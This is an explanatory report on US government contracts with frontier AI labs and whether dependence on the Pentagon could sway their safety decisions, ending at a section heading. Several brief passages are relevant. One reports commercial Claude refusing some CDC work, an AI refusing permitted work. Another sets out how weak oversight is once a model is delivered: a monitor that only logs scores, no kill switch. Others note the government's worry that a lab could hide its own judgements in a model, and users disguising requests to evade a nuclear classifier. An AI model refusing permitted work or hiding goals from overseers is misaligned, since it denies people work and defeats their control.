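# Government contracts and the independence of AI labs' safety decisions

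## How AI labs came to work for governments

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are American examples, and all four sell to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. These companies also do safety research, which includes making models reliable, testing them for dangerous abilities and trying to prevent misuse. They pay for it from the same accounts that receive the government's money. They also decide, within the law, when a model is safe enough to release and what customers may do with it. A government that buys from a lab may therefore gain some influence over those decisions. People disagree about whether this has happened, and about whether it would be bad when the decisions concern the country's own armed forces.

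AI labs' trade with governments is recent. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped a similar ban a year later, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the undisputed facts listed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic said in a public statement in February 2026 that those agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

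### What the labs sell, and how it reaches the Pentagon

AI labs mainly sell governments access to a model and help installing it. Through a programme called OpenAI for Government, OpenAI (2025) offered federal, state and local agencies versions of ChatGPT that run in secure environments, hands-on support, advance notice of new products and, for a limited number of customers, custom models for national security. Anthropic has its own national security models, called Claude Gov. Much of the work is clerical. OpenAI reported that state employees in a Pennsylvania pilot saved about 105 minutes a day on routine tasks, and it similarly described its new Pentagon contract as help with health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence. The official award notice, in the U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), states the military purpose more directly, describing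 prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains".

A lab can sign a contract directly with the Pentagon, but agencies often rent its model from a cloud company that already runs data centres secure enough for government secrets. Microsoft's Azure service, which includes OpenAI's models, won approval at the highest classification level months before OpenAI signed its own agreement in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). Anthropic said when it announced its Pentagon award that Claude Gov runs on Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Google has its own cloud business, so it needs no such partner. Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, presented the company's Pentagon deal as covering both AI and cloud services.

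AI labs also reach governments through contractors. Defence and intelligence agencies use software from Palantir, a data analytics firm. In November 2024, Palantir began to offer Claude inside its platform, with Amazon as host (*Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*). Under this arrangement, an agency buys Palantir's software and gets Claude as a component. The Pentagon also builds commercial models into systems its staff already use. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) named an Army workspace that runs on software called Ask Sage, and two data platforms, Advana and the Maven Smart System.

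Civilian agencies mostly need none of this. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of the whole government, made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under a programme called OneGov, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. GSA (2025) announced that the Anthropic agreement opened Claude to all three branches of government.

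When a lab sells to the Pentagon through Palantir or Amazon, its contract is with that firm, and its rules apply to the Pentagon through terms the firm has accepted. The firm also pays the lab, although the government could still cause the lab to lose that revenue. A list of the lab's government contracts will not show this indirect exposure. The court found that after the government turned against Anthropic in early 2026, one of Anthropic's partners, with a multi-million-dollar annual contract, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the US Food and Drug Administration.

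### The agreements of 2025

On 14 July 2025 CDAO announced awards to all four labs, each with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI had won its award on 16 June. xAI, Elon Musk's company, publicised its award on the day of the announcement (Axios, *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*, 2025). The official notice names AIQ Phase LLC, apparently the entity through which xAI signed.

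A contract ceiling is the most that a contract can pay. The sum the government has committed is its "obligation", which GAO's *B-116795* describes as "a definite commitment which creates a legal liability" to pay. The U.S. Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) puts that sum at $1,999,998 each for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase, and OpenAI's notice gives the same figure. The Pentagon therefore committed just under $8 million to the four labs together at signing, one per cent of the $800 million in combined ceilings reported in headlines.

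At the time, Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* described OpenAI's award as firmer than most big Pentagon technology contracts, which spread their money over many years and guarantee little of it, because OpenAI's was due to be completed within about a year. The award has since proved less firm than that. At the end of March 2026, HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an entry in a database of federal contracts, still listed only about $2.0 million as committed. The end date had moved to June 2027, and the potential value had risen by one dollar. An older entry for Anthropic, HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*, lists the same $2.0 million as of August 2025. Each entry covers a single agreement and leaves out sales through cloud companies and contractors, so neither gives a lab's whole income from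 the Pentagon. But they show that these agreements did not guarantee each lab $200 million. Breaking Defense calculated that the $200 million ceiling was 2 per cent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI then claimed, whereas the committed sum is 0.02 per cent of it.

The legal form of the deals partly explains why a company would care about so little money. All four are prototype "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary federal contracts. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) says the two sides can start from a "blank sheet of paper". A prototype can be a proof of concept or a new military application of a commercial product, which roughly describes adapting a chatbot for the Pentagon. If the prototype succeeds and the Pentagon chose the supplier competitively, it may award the follow-on production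 work without another competition. HigherGov lists both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements as competed.

Follow-on work can be worth far more than the prototype. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for an augmented-reality headset, then cut the award back after the headset ran into technical trouble. GAO found that the Pentagon does not know to what extent its prototype agreements lead to production, so a lab can only guess whether it will get the next contract. Still, the hope of later work may well influence a lab's managers more than the $2 million does.

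GAO warns that the freedom to write terms from scratch brings less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts do. This freedom also leaves the two parties to negotiate any limits on how the military may use a model.

Classified work also requires security clearances, for companies as well as individuals. A company needs a facility clearance, which is the government's permission to support classified projects. Anthropic obtained one at the Top Secret level after 18 months of vetting. (Claude also passed FedRAMP, a separate scheme that certifies cloud services for sensitive but unclassified information, in June 2025.) Such long vetting delays a lab's entry into the market and makes it slow for the Pentagon to replace a lab it relies on. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that Claude was "reportedly" the only frontier model on the Pentagon's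 classified systems that March. This is one litigant's claim, and it seems slightly at odds with Microsoft's earlier approval for OpenAI's models, though a model can be approved without being used. If the claim is right, the Pentagon depended on Anthropic as well as Anthropic on the Pentagon.

### What protects a model once the government has it

Litigation produced the best account of how much control a lab keeps. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use. The Pentagon then declared it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, and Anthropic sued. In one of the two resulting cases, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude and noted that only some of them exist in Claude Gov.

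Anthropic first uses what researchers call alignment techniques to train Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably. Training changes the model itself, so its effects are present in every copy. The court did not explain how Claude Gov's training differs from the commercial model's, but one incident suggests that the two models behave differently. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to get the model to do the agency's work.

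Commercial Claude also has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or change the model's behaviour.

The last layer is the usage policy, a lab's rules on what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. As of January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These are Anthropic's two red lines, uses the company says it will not permit.

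The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit", and the way the Pentagon receives a model shows why. Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test it, without Anthropic's supervision, before anyone may use it in operations. After that, Anthropic cannot alter the model, shut it down or read the prompts. To change anything, it must train a new model and deliver that for fresh testing. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company also told an appeals court it had no "kill switch".

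If an analyst used Claude Gov to compile files on thousands of Americans, this would violate the policy, but the prompts would still run unless the model's training led it to refuse. The monitor might log a high risk score where Anthropic could not see it. Anthropic would learn of the breach only if someone told it, and could then respond as any party to a contract can, for example by protesting, suing or declining to supply the next model. Anthropic has no clearer view of real cases. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

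A lab's remaining power over a model comes from training it before delivery. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic could use this stage to secretly build its own moral judgements into a model. That is a fair worry about any system whose workings nobody can fully inspect, though the court noted that the Pentagon had not explained why its own tests would miss such a change. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, OpenAI says it has solved the problem of control differently, through the way it deploys its models, strong contract terms and staff with clearances who work beside government personnel. Those staff could observe more than Anthropic can, but the contract determines whether they could stop anything.

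### Dependence and independence

A company's financial dependence on a customer is how much the company would be harmed, given its alternatives, if the customer stopped paying or turned others against the company. Share of revenue is a poor measure of this. A lab that earned 1 per cent of its revenue from the Pentagon could depend on it heavily if the Pentagon could frighten away the lab's cloud provider, and a lab that earned 20 per cent might depend on it very little if other buyers were waiting for the same computing capacity.

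Independence is a lab's ability to make and publish safety decisions that a major customer dislikes. A lab that agrees with the Pentagon may still be fully independent, so outsiders can't judge its independence from agreement alone. An independent lab can also be wrong. The Pentagon holds that the president and his appointees should decide how the armed forces fight. Anthropic accepts that military decisions belong to the department, but they disagree about whether a supplier may attach conditions to its own product.

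It helps to ask separately whether a lab needs the government's money, whether the government uses that need as leverage, and whether the lab's safety decisions change as a result. A lab may need a contract badly and never come under pressure, or it may come under heavy pressure and refuse, as Anthropic did in 2026. A lab may also loosen a rule without being asked, either because its managers guess what a future customer will want or because they have changed their minds about the risk. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason applied.

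The available evidence answers some of these questions better than others. Company accounts can show how much a lab earns from governments, but not what its managers feared losing. Theory can explain how a large customer might influence a lab, but cannot establish that any customer did. Studies of other fields have measured whether funders' money shifts research and judgement there, and applying their findings to AI labs requires showing that the cases are alike. Unredacted parts of contracts record what the parties agreed, though not what they did afterwards. If a lab changes a policy shortly before a government sale, the timing alone does not show that the two are connected. The labs' answers to the Pentagon's demand of 2026 come closest to a controlled comparison because all four faced much the same request, but four is a small sample and the labs differ in many other ways. Court records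 contain emails and sworn statements about why the government acted, and much less about why other labs agreed. Later financial results put some bounds on what refusal cost Anthropic, but do not show what it would have earned had it agreed.

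## What company accounts show about government revenue and safety research

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements are small compared with the revenue of the labs that signed them. Even if the Pentagon paid the full ceiling of Anthropic's agreement, the money would be about 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its 2026 sales pace. But xAI's parent company, SpaceX, earns a fifth of its revenue from American agencies. A lab could also lose more than contract revenue, because other firms may stop dealing with it and governments may withdraw help with safety that doesn't appear in its accounts.

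### What the labs earn from governments

A company must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it a week later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported from the amended version that Anthropic's revenue was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.956 billion in the third quarter. The nine-month total was $33.242 billion, a yearly rate of about $44.3 billion.

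According to the figures Rijo quoted, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 had each brought in more than $10 million. These figures do not separate government agencies from companies, so any estimate of the government's share of revenue has to start from the contracts.

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement has a ceiling of $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year. That is 0.2 per cent of the company's yearly revenue rate for 2026. When the agreement began, the share was 1.8 per cent, based on revenue of $1.382 billion in the third quarter of 2025, a yearly rate of $5.5 billion. The share fell by seven-eighths in about a year because other customers bought much more.

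Less is public about the other labs. OpenAI filed for its own share sale in June 2026, according to PitchBook (2026), but the filing was confidential, so it gave the public no information about government sales. Breaking Defense calculated its figure of 2 per cent by dividing the full contract ceiling by a single year's revenue, so the share would be 1 per cent if the Pentagon spread the money over two years. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. It reports its cloud business as a single segment and does not say how much of that segment's revenue comes from governments.

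xAI's figures come from SpaceX, which absorbed the lab in February 2026 and filed an S-1 of its own that May. SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). This segment also includes the social network X, so xAI alone earned less.

The table compares each lab's revenue with the roughly $2 million that the Pentagon committed to each lab at signing, and with $100 million, the yearly average if the Pentagon pays the full ceiling over two years.

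| Lab | Yearly revenue | $100 million as a share | $2 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its rate for July to September 2025 | $5.5 billion | 1.8% | 0.04% |
| Anthropic, at its rate for January to September 2026 | $44.3 billion | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| OpenAI, at its rate in June 2025 | $10 billion | 1% | 0.02% |
| xAI together with X, 2025 | $3.2 billion | 3.1% | 0.06% |
| Google (all of Alphabet), 2024 | about $350 billion | 0.03% | 0.0006% |

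These shares leave out whatever agencies pay for the same models through Palantir, Amazon, Microsoft and other sellers. Federal spending records are little help because they normally list the contract holder, not the lab whose model it resells. The civilian agreements of August 2025 added almost no revenue at first, since OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models to agencies for $1.

The true figure for Anthropic could therefore be several times higher. But even if agencies paid Anthropic $1 billion a year through all routes combined, ten times the average under the Pentagon ceiling, governments would supply only 2.3 per cent of its revenue.

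Traditional defence contractors depend far more on government sales than AI labs do. Lockheed Martin, the largest in the United States, makes nearly three-quarters of its sales to the US government and most of the rest to foreign governments. To match that share, Anthropic would need about $32 billion a year from the US government. An AI lab that lost its Pentagon contracts could also keep selling much the same model to banks and hospitals, while Lockheed has no such market for its fighter aircraft.

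### xAI and its parent company

SpaceX had revenue of roughly $18.7 billion in 2025, and one-fifth of it came from work for US government agencies, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). That government revenue, about $3.7 billion, is more than the AI segment's revenue from all its customers. It covers the whole group, including rockets and satellites, and xAI's share is probably small.

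xAI could still be the most exposed of the four labs. If it refused a Pentagon demand about its Grok models, SpaceX's managers would have to consider the group's rocket launches and satellite services as well as one AI contract. SpaceX told investors that strong relationships with US agencies were crucial to its businesses, and that strain in those relationships could hurt its ability to keep and win customers, according to The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026).

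This does not show that xAI has ever changed a safety decision to protect a launch contract. The government also needs SpaceX, which has few rivals in launching large satellites. SpaceX warned investors that it might prioritise its plans for data centres in orbit over new government work, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. A company as dependent on the Pentagon as Lockheed would be unlikely to write that.

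### Exposure through customers and contractors

Anthropic's warnings to investors concern much more money than its Pentagon agreement. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that, in a prospectus Reuters saw, the company said it "may experience material revenue losses" from the supply chain risk designation of February 2026 and the president's order to federal agencies to stop using its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic also warned that customers might delay or forgo purchases, or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

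In its court case, Anthropic said it could lose billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. That would be at least ten times the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. Prospectus warnings and loss estimates made in court both call for some skepticism. Companies list every plausible danger in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later shareholder lawsuits, and a company asking a court for urgent help has reason to give a high estimate of its losses.

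The size of the exposure depends heavily on what the designation legally forbids. According to *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Willkie, the statute the Pentagon seemed to be relying on lets defence agencies exclude bidders whose products or services include the designated technology. A contractor whose product includes Claude may then have to choose between Claude and the Pentagon's business.

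Anthropic argued that this choice covers only work on Pentagon contracts, and that contractors may keep using Claude for everything else. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had implied a much wider ban, under which nobody who does business with the military could do business with Anthropic. If a manufacturer used Claude both to design missile parts and to answer its commercial customers' emails, it would have to remove Claude only from the missile work on Anthropic's reading, but stop buying Claude altogether on Hegseth's. The wider ban would also have applied to Amazon and Google, which supply the Pentagon and provide Anthropic with computing power.

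Software companies face a similar choice over sales to civilian agencies. Figma, a design software company, uses Claude for AI features in products it sells to the federal government. In May 2026 it warned investors that Anthropic's dispute with the government might hurt those sales if the government barred Anthropic and Figma could not find a suitable replacement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). As with sales through Palantir, this money reaches Anthropic as ordinary commercial revenue. Figma might also drop Claude for its other customers to avoid running two models, and Anthropic would then lose that revenue too.

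Company filings give some idea of how many firms have dealings of this kind. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that 999 filings in the Securities and Exchange Commission's database named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, none of them filed by Anthropic. Many are probably passing mentions, or several filings by one company, so the count does not measure revenue at risk. It does suggest that a dispute with the government could affect a great many firms.

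### Exposure through computing power

Labs train and run their models in data centres that they largely rent from other companies, and a lab that lost its computing power could not serve customers. Rijo reported that Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, spread over roughly two decades and almost all for computing and infrastructure. About $121.3 billion of that is for Google's cloud. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). That is $15 billion a year, or 150 times the yearly average under the Pentagon ceiling.

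Both suppliers own rival labs, and both sell to the government. The contract with SpaceX runs to May 2029 but can be cancelled, according to Cape Fear Advisors. An administration that wanted to hurt Anthropic could therefore try to do so by pressuring these suppliers, even if it bought nothing from Anthropic.

The known dealings do not suggest that the designation deterred Anthropic's suppliers. SpaceX disclosed its agreement with Anthropic in May 2026, three months after the designation. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion in the November one. Two companies with a lot of government business were willing to keep selling to a firm the Pentagon had called a security risk. They might have behaved differently if the government had enforced Hegseth's wider reading.

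The commitments also make Anthropic more sensitive to lost sales of any kind, because it owes the money regardless of how much it sells. The $895.4 billion is about 20 times its yearly revenue at the 2026 rate. Anthropic can meet the commitments only if its revenue keeps growing, so a government could do more damage by slowing that growth somewhat than by cancelling a contract.

### Exposure through investors

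Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still held $131 billion. That is enough to replace the full $200 million contract ceiling 655 times.

The company then went public. Anthropic (2026) announced in November that the offering had closed with the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. Part of that went to existing shareholders who sold their own shares. The 147 million shares that Anthropic sold under an option for the banks running the sale were alone worth $12.2 billion before fees.

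A government could frighten away investors as well as customers. Some investors would face pressure both as shareholders and as business partners, since Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that the holders of one class of non-voting shares are mainly "strategic business partners". Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic and invest in it.

Anthropic's governance structure gives its managers some protection against shareholders who might want to settle a dispute with the government. The founders together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally has the power to choose a majority of the board. Shareholders would therefore struggle to force Anthropic to accept a government demand, though they could sell their shares or refuse to buy more.

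Money from investors can also bring pressure. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company in the S-1, and was playing down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is one commentator's reading of a document that lawyers wrote for a stock-market audience. But if he is right, a lab that can afford to ignore the Pentagon may still tone down what it says about safety for the sake of shareholders.

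### How the labs pay for safety research

A lab's safety budget can draw on sales, investors' money and research commissioned by outsiders, including governments. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, for instance, includes forecasting how adversaries might misuse AI. But Anthropic gets so much more money from sales and investors than from that agreement that commissioned work can hardly supply much of its safety budget, unless that budget is very small.

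Labs publish little about how much they spend on safety. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure is useful because it is based on computing power the lab had already used. But it covers only one week, leaves out salaries, and depends on the company's own judgement about which projects count as safety. Outsiders also cannot convert it into dollars without knowing the size of Anthropic's research budget.

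Labs' promises about safety research are a poor substitute for such counts. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team that would work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. It dissolved the team the following year, before it won its Pentagon agreement, so the Pentagon's money does not explain the decision. Safety research has to compete with a lab's other projects for resources even when no large customer is involved.

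The share of staff who work on safety would be hard to interpret even if every lab published it. Under the definition used here, an engineer who trains a model to follow instructions more reliably is doing safety research, but is also improving the product. If one lab counted this engineer as safety staff and another did not, their published shares would differ even though their work was the same.

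Staff numbers may also matter less as labs hand more of the work to their models. Nolan quoted Anthropic's statement in the S-1 that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". If models do the research, computing power becomes a larger part of the safety budget, and a lab's safety work depends more on the companies that supply that power, which for Anthropic include Google and SpaceX.

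### Why money in a common pool cannot be traced

Suppose a lab has revenue of 10, of which 0.2 comes from the government, and spends 0.5 on safety. The government then stops buying. If the managers cut every budget by the same proportion, each falls by 2 per cent and safety gets 0.49. If they take the whole loss from the safety budget, it falls by 40 per cent, to 0.3. They could also cover the loss from savings and leave safety spending unchanged.

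The lab loses the same revenue in each case, but the cut to safety ranges from nothing to 40 per cent. The managers decide the size of the cut, and no one could have predicted their decision from any set of accounts. Once the government's 0.2 is in the same account as the lab's other money, it is equally true to say that it paid for safety, or that it paid for office rent and so left other money free for safety.

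A separate account would not solve the problem. The lab could keep a promise to spend every government dollar on safety while moving 0.2 of its ordinary revenue from safety to marketing, leaving total safety spending at 0.5. To know whether government money had increased safety spending, an outsider would have to know what the managers would have spent without that money, and the managers may not know this themselves.

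The example also overstates the worst case by treating all revenue as money the lab can spend freely. Serving a customer costs money, mostly for computing. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, was about 44 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. At that margin, the invented lab would keep 0.088 of the government's 0.2. If it could stop paying for the computing that had served the government, the largest possible cut to safety would be about 18 per cent instead of 40. The lab might lose nothing if other customers were waiting for that computing power, but it would lose the full 0.2 if it had already committed to paying for the computing and nobody else wanted it.

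### Whether government work helps to fund safety

One argument for selling to governments is that the income helps to pay for safety research. It does, but only as income from any profitable customer does, and the amounts are small. If Anthropic received $100 million a year from the Pentagon and, like the invented lab, spent 5 per cent of its revenue on safety, the agreement would add $5 million a year to safety research.

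Even this estimate probably overstates how much government revenue could fund safety research, because separate models and long security vetting make government customers expensive to serve. The $2 million that the Pentagon committed at signing is unlikely to have produced any profit. The company had $131 billion in savings, so it did not need this money to pay its safety researchers.

The argument is stronger if the agreements lead to much larger ones, as the labs presumably hope. But that would also make the labs less independent, because the more their safety research relies on government income, the more a government can damage it by withdrawing its business. A lab that makes the argument sincerely also implies that its safety work depends partly on the government's goodwill.

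Government money may matter more to xAI than its own contracts suggest. SpaceX's AI arm lost $1.2 billion in 2025, while its satellite business made an adjusted profit of $7.1 billion, according to Semafor. The group's profitable businesses can therefore cover the AI arm's losses, and the US government is one of their major customers, so some public money may well help keep xAI running. How much of it pays for safety research is unknown, for the reasons the invented lab illustrates.

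### Expertise and testing from governments

Governments also give labs help that no customer or investor could supply, most clearly on nuclear weapons. A lab wants its model to explain how a reactor works but refuse to help someone build a bomb, and the facts that would help a bomb-maker most are secret. Without access to classified knowledge, a company cannot easily assess whether its model has revealed something dangerous. Anthropic itself called such assessments "challenging for a private company acting alone" (quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing*, 2025).

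The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has that knowledge. By November 2024 it was testing with Anthropic whether Claude would share sensitive nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). In August 2025 the agency and Anthropic announced a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. Anthropic had begun running it on a limited part of Claude's traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

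The classifier was right about 96 per cent of the time in early tests. According to Anthropic, it flagged no harmless conversations and caught almost 95 per cent of the concerning ones. If it performed as well in real use, students, doctors and researchers would seldom trigger a false alarm. But Anthropic ran these tests on artificial conversations, and people trying to get around a safeguard may write in ways the test's designers did not think of.

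Anthropic promised in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other labs could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. The benefit could then extend well beyond Anthropic. This is a better argument for close relations with governments than the income they provide, because a company is not entitled to nuclear secrets even if it has $131 billion in savings.

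Governments have their own reasons to want safe models, so they may help a lab even if they buy little or nothing from it. Their help is therefore not necessarily a reason to sell to the military. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models for national security risks before release, almost a year before the first of the Pentagon agreements. The nuclear tests also came before those agreements. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models too.

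Safety work and commercial work for the government overlap. Axios reported that the partnership with the NNSA was also meant to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret settings, so it served both safety and future sales. Staff with security clearances can do either kind of work. A lab that disagrees with the government over military uses may therefore also put its safety partnerships at risk.

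Something like this may have happened in 2026. After the president told agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, the NNSA sent the company stop-work orders in March, formally instructing it to pause contract work. Early that month, Salem (2026) had pointed out in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the agency was Anthropic's partner in building the nuclear safeguard. It is unclear whether the orders interrupted that joint work or only the NNSA's own use of Claude.

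The orders could not remove the finished classifier, which Anthropic runs as part of its own service. But new models may be able to provide more information about nuclear weapons than old ones, and users keep finding new ways to disguise requests, so the classifier needs new tests by people who know which answers are dangerous to keep it effective. If the NNSA's experts stopped helping, Anthropic would have to run these tests without the classified knowledge that made the partnership worth having. The government would also know less about whether one of the world's most widely used AI models could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

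## How a large customer could influence a lab's safety decisions

Sociologists who study how one organisation gains power over another have found that the size of a contract is a poor guide to the customer's influence. A customer whose contract is worth 0.2 per cent of a lab's revenue could therefore still have much influence over safety. The sociologists' theory also helps to explain why a government may come to need a lab.

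### Power and dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling any person or group simply "powerful". A manager may dominate an employee and be helpless before a landlord, so power is always power over someone. Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and he set it equal to B's dependence on A:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

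B depends more on A the more B wants something that A can grant or withhold, and less the easier it is for B to get it elsewhere. For example, a builder who badly needs a loan depends heavily on a lender, but less so if other lenders are willing to make the loan.

Power in this sense is a potential, visible only when one side asks for something the other would rather not do. A lab and a government that never quarrel may therefore still have a very unequal relationship. This power can also extend beyond the subject of the exchange. Emerson pointed out that someone who depends on another person for love and respect may follow that person into crime. Similarly, a government that buys chatbots for its purchasing staff could press the lab about what it publishes on the dangers of AI.

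Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) developed these ideas into resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations*. AcaWiki's summary of the book lists conditions that make one organisation depend on another, including how important the resource is, how much discretion the other side has over who gets it, and how concentrated control of it is.

Nienhüser (2008) explains in *Resource Dependence Theory* that a resource an organisation could not function without is critical, even if it makes up a tiny part of the organisation's needs. A restaurant may spend far less on its alcohol licence than on vegetables, but losing the licence could close it.

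Pfeffer and Salancik tested the theory on firms that sold to governments. Israeli managers whose firms made a larger share of their sales to the government said they would give up more profit to invest in a development area it had created. Among American defence contractors, the firms more dependent on government sales responded more favourably to women seeking jobs, as affirmative action law required, which illustrates how a customer's influence can serve a good purpose. Both findings are correlations, and firms that sell mainly to governments may differ in other ways. They also concern dependence on government sales, which is low for most labs.

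Nienhüser judged the theory well confirmed overall, but noted that Pfeffer and Salancik list the ways an organisation can respond to pressure without predicting which it will choose. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) added that Pfeffer and Salancik's evidence on mergers and shared directors compared whole industries, so it may not hold for single firms. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) discussed the concern, citing Pfeffer himself, that the theory is little more than an "appealing metaphor". The theory can therefore help identify where pressure on a lab might come from, but not predict whether the lab will give in.

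### How much the lab and the government need each other

A lab like Anthropic can easily replace the Pentagon's money, but the Pentagon's tolerance is much harder to replace. The government can affect things the lab can't do without, and an American lab can't turn to another national government. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia, which makes the chips Anthropic needs to survive, also does business with the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement of a ban would have required Nvidia to stop selling to Anthropic.

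Officials have a lot of discretion over whom the Pentagon buys from, but less over other buyers' choices. Anthropic argued that the supply chain statute exists "to protect the government rather than to punish a supplier" and requires the least restrictive means of protecting it. How quickly and reliably courts enforce such limits therefore affects how dependent a lab is on the government.

The Pentagon needed Anthropic too, since its classified systems apparently had no other frontier model. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that a senior official conceded in early 2026 that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. Although Anthropic could not take back the copy of Claude it had delivered, only Anthropic could train the next version.

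The government had better alternatives in the longer run. In *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, published in Schneier on Security, security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders described the leading models as nearly interchangeable, since users prefer the best ones to much lower-ranked ones only about six times in ten. They also noted that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, whose parameters are public. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, the Pentagon said by June that it had moved two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would not rely on a single provider. Emerson lists finding other sources among the ways to reduce a partner's power. The Pentagon did this within months, but few of the contractors that Anthropic might lose could have replaced the Pentagon as a customer.

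When a buyer and a supplier need each other, each still has the power to hurt the other. Gulati and Sytch (2007) distinguished how much the two sides depend on each other in total from how unequal their dependence is, and found that high total dependence improved procurement relationships. That would suggest the Pentagon and a lab that depend heavily on each other should get along well.

*Why Did the Pentagon Turn on Anthropic?* (Shazhaev, 2026) argues nearly the opposite, that governments press a supplier to change its rules only once they rely on its product and cannot easily replace it. The two claims are compatible if the relationship works well until the parties disagree about something neither will give up. At that point the government has a reason to press the lab, because it needs Claude and can't simply stop buying it, and it has the means to do so because the lab also depends on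 the government.

### How influence could reach a safety decision

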